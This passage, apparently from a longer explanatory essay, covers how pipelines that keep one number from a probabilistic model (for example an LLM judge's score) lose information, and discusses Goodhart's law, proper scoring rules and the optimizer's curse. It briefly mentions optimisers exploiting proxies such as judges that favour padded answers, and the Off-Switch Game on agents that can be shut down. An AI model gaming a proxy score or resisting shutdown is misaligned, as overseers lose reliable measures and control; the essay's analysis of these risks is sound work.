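# Proxy collapse: what happens when an automated pipeline keeps one number from a probabilistic model

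## What does a pipeline throw away when it keeps one number?

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible value of what it predicts. Statisticians call these probabilities a predictive distribution. A weather model might put 70% on a dry day and 30% on rain, while a hospital's planning model might spread its probability over stays of two to twenty days. The software that receives the distribution often keeps a single number from it, such as the average or the most likely value, and passes on only that. Other programs or people then rank options by that number, train new models on it or act on it.

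Reducing a model's output distribution to one metric often does no harm. It causes problems when later stages of the pipeline optimize for that metric, because they then favour anything that raises it, including errors, and it becomes a worse measure of what it stood for. Proxy collapse is a convenient label for this pattern, though not an established term. It differs from model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models trained over time on more and more AI-generated data, because proxy collapse can occur in a single pass without retraining. It also differs from mode collapse, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes as the narrowing of a language model's answers to a small set of favoured responses. Proxy collapse reduces the information kept about each output, but the outputs themselves may stay as varied as before.

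### One distribution, several numbers

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, but grants that decision making, reporting requirements and tradition often call for a single value. This value is called a point estimate, and there are several kinds. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The mode is the most probable value. A quantile is the lowest value at which the probability, added up from the bottom, reaches a chosen level, such as 10% for the 10% quantile. The median is the 50% quantile.

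People who ask for a "best prediction" rarely specify which summary of the distribution they want. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that some forecasters will then report a mean, others a median or a mode, and others a quantile that reflects which errors they consider worse. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore report different numbers, and a reader who sees only the numbers will think the forecasters disagree about the world.

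Developers now routinely use one language model to grade another's answers, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) describe how the scoring works. The prompt asks the judge for a score on a scale that starts at 1. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible token. When the judge gives its score, it has therefore computed a probability for 1, another for 2, and so on up the scale. A common practice is to keep only the most likely score and discard the rest of the distribution.

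Suppose such a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. It assigns answer A a probability of 0.55 for a score of 4 and 0.45 for a score of 1. It assigns answer B a probability of 0.6 for a score of 3 and 0.4 for a score of 4.

| What the pipeline keeps | Answer A | Answer B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 4 | 3 | A |
| Median | 4 | 3 | A |
| Mean | 2.65 | 3.4 | B |
| 1% quantile | 1 | 3 | B |

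A's mean is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.65, and B's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The winner changes between rows of the table even though the answers and the judge stay the same.

Nobody who receives only A's mode or mean can recover the 45% chance that A deserves the worst score on the scale. An answer that the judge rated 4 with complete certainty would have the same mode as A. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that taking the mode can give different distributions the same score, which discards their shape and uncertainty. It proposes using the mean instead, which changes whenever the judge moves some probability up or down the scale. But the mean has a milder form of the same defect. A distribution with 0.35 on 2 and 0.65 on 3 also has a mean of 2.65, with no chance of a 1. The 1% quantile does expose A's bad case, though it would also be 1 if the chance of a 1 were 2% instead of 45%.

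Which answer is better depends on the use. If the answers are medical instructions and a 1 means a dangerous one, B is clearly better. If a reader will check the result and can discard a bad one without harm, A may be better, since its chance of earning a 4 is 0.55 against B's 0.40. A person with both distributions can choose according to the use, but a person with only "4 and 3", or only "2.65 and 3.4", has to accept whichever answer has the higher number.

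The lost 45% may reflect disagreement as well as uncertainty. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's score distribution as holding information about both, and a split between 4 and 1 could reflect a question on which competent readers would disagree. The figure is also worth keeping only so far as it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If answers with a stated 45% chance of a 1 deserve a 1 only one time in twenty, discarding the distribution loses much less than the 45% suggests.

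### Where the probabilities drop out

A score like the judge's is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome we want, in this case an answer that helps the person who asked. An optimiser is any process that favours options with a higher score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as using a function to score a space of options, then choosing one that scores highly. By that description, sorting a list and taking the top item is optimisation, and so is a manager's hiring by test result.

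One kind of pipeline produces training data for a language model. A model generates candidate answers, a judge scores them, and software ranks them. Answers that reach a cutoff value go to users or into a dataset, and a new model trains on the dataset. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build the data that teaches models human preferences, describes a similar sequence and stresses that it is a loop, since the newly trained model generates the next round of candidates.

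The pipeline can lose information about probabilities at each of these steps. The generating model has a distribution over possible answers, and the pipeline draws only one or a handful from it, so a question on which the model splits its probability evenly between two dates can produce a single date with no sign of doubt. The scoring step keeps a digit or an average. Ranking then removes the size of the gaps, so scores of 3.4 and 2.65 become first and second place, just as 3.4 and 3.39 would. The cutoff leaves only pass or fail. With a pass mark of 4, answer A passes and B fails if the pipeline kept modes, but both fail if it kept means. With a pass mark of 3, both pass if it kept modes, but only B passes if it kept means.

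After applying the cutoff, the pipeline usually acts on the result without human review. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) observe in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* that a judge inside a pipeline outputs a decision for the pipeline to execute, rather than a measurement for a human to read later. So no one is in a position to ask how sure the judge was. Retraining makes this loss of information permanent. If A passed on its mode, it enters the dataset on equal terms with answers the judge was certain about, and the new model learns to write more answers like it, whether A earned the 4 through real quality or a quirk of the judge.

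Engineers routinely make reductions of this sort. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned web documents into instruction-and-answer pairs on a very large scale. They matched documents to instruction templates with a hand-picked similarity cutoff of 0.865. A small judge model then scored the pairs from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (answers the query without padding), and the pipeline kept those that scored 4 or more. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a pipeline with more steps. A language model scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the developers trained a cheaper classifier to imitate those scores. They rounded the classifier's output to whole numbers, so pages at 2.6 and 3.4 both became a 3, and then applied a cutoff of 3. This cut the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. At that cutoff the classifier reached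 82% on F1, a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. That figure was calculated against the language model's scores, so it measures how well one proxy tracked another, not how well either tracked what a student could learn from the page.

A pipeline can discard a great deal of information and still be better than no filter. Both projects worked by their developers' own tests. Models trained on the FineInstructions data outperformed those trained on the usual raw text, and the filtered FineWeb collection beat the other open web datasets on educational benchmarks.

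### Uncertainty, merged qualities and labels

Writers use "collapsing to a scalar" for several operations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Proxy collapse concerns summarising uncertainty about one quantity. In the A and B example, the judge has a distribution over possible values of a single score, and the pipeline reports only one value.

Merging several qualities into one score is a different operation, and it loses information even when the judge has no doubts. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. The model reasons that Qatar was the host, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The last step follows from the one before it and the text reads fluently, but the claim about the capital is false, and the first document a search returns would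 contradict it. A judge that gives one mark for "quality" can still rate the chain highly, because the mark combines logic and factual support and cannot show that one is good and the other bad. Adding a probability distribution over the mark would not fix this, because the judge might be entirely confident in the mark.

Weights do not fully solve the problem either. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had noted that a single reward signal can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, accepts this but objects that linear weights limit which solutions an optimiser can find. Suppose three answers have marks for helpfulness and safety of 5 and 1, 1 and 5, and 2.9 and 2.9. However the weight is split between the two qualities, one of the lopsided answers will total at least 3, so the balanced answer at 2.9 never wins, even if the designer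 wanted it. Song's survey connects the same compression to what practitioners call the alignment tax, where training on a unified reward improves the qualities that are easy to raise at the expense of others.

For a yes-or-no question, one probability is the entire predictive distribution, so a system that reports "0.3 chance of a tumour" has thrown away nothing. Information is lost when software replaces 0.3 with "no tumour". In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the standard prediction function does this with a default cutoff of 0.5. The library's own guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, warns that this default is far from ideal for most uses. It gives the example of doctors who would rather run an unnecessary test than miss a cancer, and who should therefore act on a probability well below 0.5. In another of its examples, a cutoff tuned to an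 insurance company's costs was about 0.02. A label therefore combines a prediction with a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) calls classification a premature decision because whoever sets the cutoff makes that judgement for everyone who later uses the label.

A pipeline may perform all of these operations on the same item, and the effects of one can look like those of another. A judge's split between 4 and 1 on answer A might reflect doubt about one quality, or it might come from merging two qualities, sound reasoning that deserves a 4 and a doubtful fact that deserves a 1. The distribution alone does not show which explanation is right, but it does show that the answer needs a closer look.

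### Goodhart's law

The standard account of why a lossy number gets worse with use comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and the economist Charles Goodhart reviewed the results in a paper a few years later. Its abstract, reprinted in Goodhart (1984), describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The paper, *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), became famous for the remark that a regularity people have found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

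In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. Their basic model has a goal G that nobody can observe directly, a proxy M that stands in for it, and a rule that admits any option for which M is at least some cutoff c.

- Regressional Goodhart arises because selection for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise: a basketball team that drafts on height alone should expect its players to be less good than their height suggested.
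- Extremal Goodhart arises when selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds: a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit stops being a guide to storm damage in exactly the worst storms.
- Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy and the goal does not follow: carrying an umbrella goes with rain but will not bring it on.
- Adversarial Goodhart arises when other parties with aims of their own exploit the measure: in a story from colonial India that may be legend, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

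The basketball and umbrella examples come from Demski and Garrabrant. In the simplest regressional model, the proxy is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Options with a very high M tend to have a high G and a positive error, so for the options that pass, G is lower than M on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Goodhart's law and the loss of the distribution are separate problems, and a pipeline can have either without the other. Song's survey reports that language-model judges tend to favour longer responses. A pipeline that kept such a judge's full distribution would still reward padding, because the distribution describes uncertainty about the judge's score, not about whether that score is the right target. Reducing the distribution to one number also discards information about risk that the judge had provided. Once A's 4 is in a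 list with other 4s, an optimiser cannot prefer the more secure ones, and this matters more the harder it selects. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear at increasing levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial, so a proxy's success under mild selection is only limited evidence that it will hold up under stronger selection.

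## When is one number enough?

For many decisions, a pipeline can keep only the mean and choose just as well. Suppose a driver has two routes. One always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 40 or 70 with equal chance. If the driver cares only about the average journey time, the second route is better because its mean is 55 minutes. It would still be better if its two possible times were 10 and 100 minutes, since the mean would be the same.

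The mean is enough here because the payoff is linear in the unknown, meaning each extra minute is equally bad for the driver. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on prediction models that feed optimisation software, gives the general form. Let c be a list of unknown costs, w the decision and x what the decision-maker already knows. The expected total cost is E[c·w | x] = E[c | x]·w, so the distribution of c affects the choice only through its mean. This covers shortest routes, matching, ranking and picking the top few items from a list. A pipeline that selects the ten answers with the highest total expected score therefore loses nothing by keeping only the judge's mean for each one, as long as the means are right.

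The means need not be very accurate. A driver who wrongly believes that the second route averages 30 minutes still takes it. Errors matter near the point where the decision changes, and a good overall fit does not guarantee accuracy there. In Liu's two-route example, one route has a fixed cost of 1 and the other's cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The right choice changes at about x = 1. An ordinary least-squares line fits the data much better than another line, but it puts the change at x = 4, so travellers who follow it take the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. The other line puts the change in the right place and gives nearly optimal choices.

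### Certainty equivalence

The mean also suffices when the loss is quadratic. If the loss from choosing a number a is its squared distance from an unknown Y, the expected loss is (a − mean of Y)² + variance of Y. The choice of a affects only the first term, so the best a is the mean, however wide the distribution.

Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 extended this to decisions made over several periods, a result economists call certainty equivalence. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions the best first-period action is the one a planner would take after setting every uncertain element to its mean. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, give the usual conditions: the payoff is quadratic, the equations linking one period to the next are linear, the random shocks follow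 a normal distribution, and the decision-maker knows the model. The planner can then solve the problem as if the future were known and substitute forecasts for the unknown values.

QuantEcon's programming lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result on a small problem of this kind. Raising the standard deviation of the shocks from 0 to 3 leaves the decision rule unchanged, but the expected cost grows with the variance. The mean is therefore enough to choose the action but not to predict its cost, so a planner who must set aside money for bad outcomes still needs the variance. Hansen and Sargent show that a planner who doubts the model can still separate optimising from forecasting, but the forecasts then come from a deliberately pessimistic version of the model, and the volatility of the shocks affects the decision.

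Similar reasoning applies to an AI agent that is unsure of its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses this for agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. Such an agent behaves identically if its designer replaces a distribution over reward functions with its mean. This is because total reward is a sum, so its expected value is linear in the rewards. But the equivalence assumes that the agent cannot learn more about its reward, and the paper models a case where it can, a robot that a human can switch off.

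### Where the mean fails

A shop must order stock for one day. Demand will be 50 or 150 units with equal chance. The shop buys each unit for 4 and sells it for 10, and unsold stock is worthless. Mean demand is 100, so a manager who plans on the mean orders 100 units and expects a profit of 100 × (10 − 4) = 600.

| Order | Profit if demand is 50 | Profit if demand is 150 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
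| 50 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 350 |
| 150 | −100 | 900 | 400 |

The manager's profit of 600 is the best case for that order, and the average is 350. With 100 units in stock, the shop sells either 50 or 100, which averages 75. The missing 25 sales at 10 each account for the gap of 250. Using mean demand overstates the average profit here because profit rises with demand only until the shop sells out, then stays flat. When a payoff curve bends downwards like this, the average payoff is lower than the payoff at the average. This is Jensen's inequality.

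The mean also leads to the wrong order. Every unit beyond the first 50 costs 4 and has an even chance of bringing in 10, for an average gain of 1, so the shop should keep adding units until it reaches 150. In general, let c_u be the profit lost on each unit the shop is short and c_o the loss on each unit left over. The best order is the quantile of demand at level q = c_u/(c_u + c_o). Here q = 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, and the 60% quantile of demand is 150. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) contains a short proof. The expected cost of ordering *a* units equals a constant plus (c_u + c_o) times the integral of F(z) − q from 0 to *a*, where F(z) is the probability that demand is at most z. Extra units lower the cost while F(z) is below q and raise it once F(z) exceeds q.

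One number is therefore enough for this shop, but the right number depends on costs that the forecaster may not know. If the unit cost were 6 instead of 4, the level would fall to 0.4 and the best order would be 50, for a profit of 200. If a shop with that unit cost received only the number 150 and ordered that many, its profit would average 100, and it could not work out the better order from that number. The mean would not be the best order for either shop.

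The mean can also be insufficient when evidence will arrive before a later choice. Suppose the shop is sure to sell 100 units but does not know the wholesale price, which is equally likely to be 2 or 14. If it must order before learning the price, its profit is linear in the price, so the mean price of 8 gives the correct average profit of 200. If it can see the price first, it orders at 2 and declines at 14, for an average profit of 400. The shop should therefore rent a stall for the day at 300, although a calculation with the mean price would show a loss. Liu explains that the mean is generally not enough when the unknown multiplies a decision that someone will make after learning its value, because the best decision may depend on that value. If the two possible prices were 2 and 6, the shop would order at either one, so the mean price would be enough.

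Keeping one number also causes trouble when estimates are combined. Suppose two such shops, each with a unit cost of 4, share a warehouse, and their demands are independent. Each shop reports its 60% quantile, 150, and the warehouse manager adds them and orders 300, which earns 800 on average. But combined demand is 100, 200 or 300 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its 60% quantile is 200, and ordering 200 earns 950 on average. Ordering 300 would be right if the two demands always moved together. Quantiles, unlike means, cannot always be added. To choose the right order, the manager needs to know how the demands are related, which cannot be determined even from the two shops' full distributions.

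Merging two estimates of the same quantity well also requires information about their errors. If one forecaster estimates 100 and another 140, a plain average gives 120. But if their errors are independent, with typical sizes of 10 and 30, the first estimate should get nine times the weight of the second, and the best combination is 104.

For some problems, no single number is enough, even when every cost is known in advance. *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025) studies networks of stocking problems in which customers' demands are correlated and change over time. It gives examples in which no point estimate of demand leads to the best decision when used in the planning problem. It also shows when such an estimate exists and how to compute it. In experiments on real data, planning with the corrected estimate cost substantially less than planning in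 the usual way.

The harm from plugging in the mean depends on the problem. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* include an example in which the unknown is almost always −1 but on rare occasions very large, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Acting as if it were 0 leads to nearly three times the loss of the best choice. The shop gives up only 50 out of 400 by ordering the mean.

### Matching the number to the loss

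A loss function elicits a summary of a distribution if reporting that summary gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one to the absolute error when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts one when it is above, so the expected error is lowest when half the probability lies on each side. Pinball loss elicits a quantile by weighting errors differently in the two directions. At level 0.6, the loss is 0.6 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.4 for each unit it is below. The shop's costs of 6 and 4 are this loss multiplied by ten.

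The best single number for answer A depends on the loss. The judge assigned probability 0.55 to a score of 4 and 0.45 to a score of 1, which gives a mean of 2.65. Under squared error, reporting the mean has an expected loss of about 2.23, compared with 4.05 for reporting 4. Under absolute error, reporting 4 is better, with an expected loss of 1.35 compared with about 1.49 for the mean. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) recommends predicting the full distribution of demand, then using it to calculate the number that suits the cost function. A retailer can then use one forecast for products with different margins.

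Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either say which summary they want or disclose the scoring function in advance. He supports this with a simulation of a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally large. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and reports the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored all three on 100,000 forecasts. Lower scores are better, and relative error is the error divided by the forecast.

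| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day in question, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error. The statistician loses on absolute error because she reports means. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation the medians are less than half as large as the means. A forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge and learns the measure in advance can reduce the absolute error to 0.86.

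Percentage error divides the error by the outcome. In the simulation, its expected score keeps improving as the forecast shrinks towards zero, so a company that used it to choose among forecasters of such an asset would favour whoever forecast values closest to zero. In three of the four surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

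Some summaries have no scoring function that elicits them. One is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the losses in the worst part of a distribution. Gneiting cites a test that every elicitable summary must pass. If two distributions have the same value of the summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. Variance fails this test because a distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 0.25. So no score can reward honest reports of variance alone, though a score can reward honest reports of the mean and variance together.

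### Proper scoring rules

Scoring rules can evaluate a forecaster who reports a whole distribution. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The oldest example is the Brier score, from 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. If she believes the probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0 gives 0.30.

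The absolute difference |p − y| is not a proper scoring rule. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below. With a belief of 0.3, reporting 0 gives an expected loss of 0.30, while reporting 0.3 gives 0.42. A model trained on this loss would learn to output only 0 or 1, so the uncertainty would be lost before the pipeline applied any cutoff.

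A proper rule that is not strictly proper can leave most of the distribution unlearned. Gneiting shows that any scoring function suited to a point forecast becomes a proper scoring rule when used to score a distribution through that one summary. For example, scoring a demand distribution by the squared error of its mean is proper, but it rewards only getting the mean right. Developers who want a pipeline to pass on distributions need a score that covers the whole distribution. For real-valued quantities, Waghmare and Ziegel describe the continuous ranked probability score, which is strictly proper and adds up the Brier scores for the events "demand is at most x" over every x. Even strictly proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, so the choice of rule should still reflect what the forecast is for.

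### Why later steps cannot restore lost information

In the earlier shop example with a unit cost of 4, let q be the probability that demand will be 150. Ordering 50 units earns 300 whatever q is. Ordering 100 earns 100 + 500q on average, and ordering 150 earns −100 + 1000q. Each is a straight line when plotted against q. An ideal decision-maker picks the order with the highest line at each value of q, so the value of the decision, V(q), follows the upper edge of the lines. It stays at 300 until q reaches 0.4 and then rises.

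For any decision about a yes-or-no outcome, the expected payoff of each action is linear in the belief q. V is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex (it can only bend upwards). Gans (2026) proves this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a paper on whether to build a user's priorities into training or apply them afterwards. Because V is convex, an ideal decision-maker never gains, on average, when a pipeline merges different beliefs into their average.

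Merging several probabilities into one loses nothing exactly when a single action is best for all of them. Suppose a forecaster can tell quiet days, with q = 0.2, from busy days, with q = 0.8, and the two are equally common. A shop that receives these probabilities orders 50 on quiet days and earns 300, and orders 150 on busy days and earns 700, for an average of 500. If the pipeline passes on only the overall figure of 0.5, the shop orders 150 every day and averages 400. But if the two probabilities were 0.5 and 0.9, the shop would order 150 on both kinds of day and average 600, whether or not it received them separately.

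No later step can restore the lost distinction. Software that receives 0.5 on both quiet and busy days has to treat them the same way, whatever cutoff or correction it applies. Gans makes the same point about a trained model whose scores no longer separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. More generally, the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if someone with the first could imitate the second by blurring what the first provides. A pipeline can always compute the mean from the distribution, but if it has only the mean, it would need new evidence about the day to tell whether it is quiet or busy.

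These results assume correct probabilities, known payoffs and a decision-maker who uses all the information without effort or expense. They also assume that nobody else changes their behaviour in response to what the decision-maker knows.

### What keeping the distribution costs

Storing a full distribution takes little space in simple cases. A judge's distribution over a five-point scale takes four numbers instead of one, since the fifth probability follows from the others. The space needed grows quickly when uncertainties are related. Fully describing how 20 yes-or-no claims might be true or false together takes 2²⁰ − 1 probabilities, more than a million, so practical systems need some approximation.

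Using a full distribution can take more computation and data than estimating one number. Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, compare two ways of using past data. A developer can estimate the expected cost of each possible decision directly, or learn the distribution of outcomes, generate scenarios from it and choose the decision with the lowest average cost across them. In their analysis of the scenario method, the bound on excess cost has one part that reflects errors in the learned distribution and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios. Halving the second part therefore takes four times as many scenarios, and adding scenarios does not reduce the first.

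A distribution also usually takes more data to learn than an expected cost, because the model has to cover every dimension of the outcome. But expected cost can jump where a price or an operating rule changes, while the distribution of outcomes varies smoothly and is therefore easier to learn from limited data. Hong and colleagues find that no method is best everywhere. They favour estimating expected cost for a stable, specialised task, and learning the distribution when several teams face the same uncertainty with different objectives. A shared distribution can be worth building even if it gives no advantage on any one team's task.

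People also have limited attention, which Gans models as a penalty that rises with the amount of information they process. When that penalty is high enough, a compressed signal can lead to better results than accurate probabilities, because the user doesn't have to work out the right cutoff. A nurse with forty patients may do better with a short list of names than with forty risk distributions. This supports showing the nurse less, but the hospital's software can still store the distributions for other uses.

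## Why does choosing the highest estimate disappoint, and when does it do harm?

Choosing the option with the highest mean works if the means are right. If they contain errors, regressional Goodhart applies, and the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if the estimates were unbiased before the choice. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

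In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of three such draws averages 0.85, so a person who picks the best-looking option expects 0.85 and gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options:

| Options, all equally good | Average gap between the top estimate and its true value |
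|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The gaps are measured in standard deviations of the noise. Each extra option widens the gap by less than the one before, but automated pipelines can compare many options. If software samples 1,000 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score overstates the answer's quality by more than three standard deviations on average.

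The effect does not depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because that option was not selected for its estimate. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

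The average gap is largest when the options are equally good. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the person picks the best option 73% of the time and the gap falls to 0.54. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation, so the gap shrinks more slowly than first reported. Errors that all the options share also do less damage. If a judge adds half a point to every answer, the ranking stays the same.

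*The Optimizer's Curse* describes an inflated forecast, but as the statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out, an inflated forecast does not necessarily mean a bad choice. In the three-option example, no other pick would have done better. The inflated forecast does harm when someone relies on it for a further decision. If adopting an option costs 0.5, an estimate of 0.85 seems to justify the expense, and the buyer loses 0.5.

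### Correcting for noise

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that an estimate V equals the true value μ plus independent normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of μ after seeing V is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

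As a function of μ this is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

corrected estimate = m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average m. The pull is stronger for noisier estimates. If every estimate has the same noise, shrinkage lowers the forecasts for above-average options but leaves the ranking alone. If the noise differs, the ranking can change. Here true values have mean 0 and variance 1:

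| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fraction of the estimate kept | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A's estimate is twice B's, but B is the better choice and has about a 73% chance of being truly worth more. If a pipeline passes on only the corrected estimates, 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, a later stage can still choose B. But if an early stage passes on 3 and 1.5 without the noise levels, a later stage cannot correct them and will choose A.

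Shrinkage also removes the average disappointment. The corrected estimate is the average true value of an option given all the evidence. Picking the option with the highest corrected estimate adds no evidence, so the chosen option is worth its corrected estimate on average.

This depends on having the right inputs, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. A pipeline that scores many items can estimate some of these distributions from its own data. The variance of its scores is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise, so if the scores have a variance of 1.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, true quality has a variance of 1. The pipeline can measure the noise by scoring the same item several times, but this won't detect an error that recurs every time, such as a judge's bias toward long answers. Using the wrong noise level can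 also produce the wrong ranking again. If someone believed that A's noise had a standard deviation of 1, A's corrected estimate would be 1.5, and it would again rank first.

When a pipeline mixes precise and noisy estimates without recording which is which, a very high estimate can be a worse sign than a fairly high one. Suppose again that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the estimates and 5 in the other half. Options with an estimate of 2 have an average true value of 0.84, but the average falls to 0.41 at an estimate of 3 and 0.18 at 4. A precise estimate hardly ever reaches 4, so an estimate that high is almost certainly a noisy one and is weak evidence of a high true value.

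Studies of success in business and other competitive fields have reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success tends to occur in unusual circumstances, where early gains lead to further gains. Early luck can then outweigh merit, so the most successful people may be less able than those just below them.

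### Two cases of selected scores

Chatbot Arena ranks language models using votes from people who compare pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own private variants on the real site and found that choosing among them could bring an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

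The 100-point gain may not all be luck. If ten variants were identical, the best score would exceed their true score by 1.54 standard deviations on average, so noise alone would produce a 100-point gain only if each score had a standard deviation of about 65 points. To the extent that the scores are more precise than that, the gain must come from real differences between variants, and it is sensible for a company to release its strongest one. Readers of the leaderboard cannot separate luck from quality, because it shows neither the number of variants tested nor the other variants' scores.

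In the second case, researchers used one model both to choose and to evaluate the choice. Several countries have used algorithms to assign refugees to cities, aiming to raise employment. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in another city, so published studies used a statistical model to predict it. They reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, applied the published method to a synthetic version of the problem in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The method still estimated gains of around 60%.

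Choosing the highest estimate can disappoint even when the model is accurate, because the algorithm sends people wherever the prediction is highest, including places where it is too high. Researchers sometimes guard against this by training one model to make the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. That would work if the second model's predictions were unbiased, but developers usually constrain models to stop them from fitting noise, which introduces small biases. These biases can become large when a new policy sends people to places where similar people rarely went in the historical data.

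Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers from a leading management journal that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two evaluated the gains with a model of this kind, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions. These counts show how common the method is but don't measure the true gains. If the historical assignments were random, researchers can instead use only the people who happened to be sent where the new policy would have sent them, and weight their outcomes accordingly. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but it is imprecise when there are many possible assignments. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two of the teams behind the refugee studies before publishing it. In response, one team started to develop estimates that don't rely on a model, and its preliminary results looked promising, so the policy itself may still work.

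### When more selection helps

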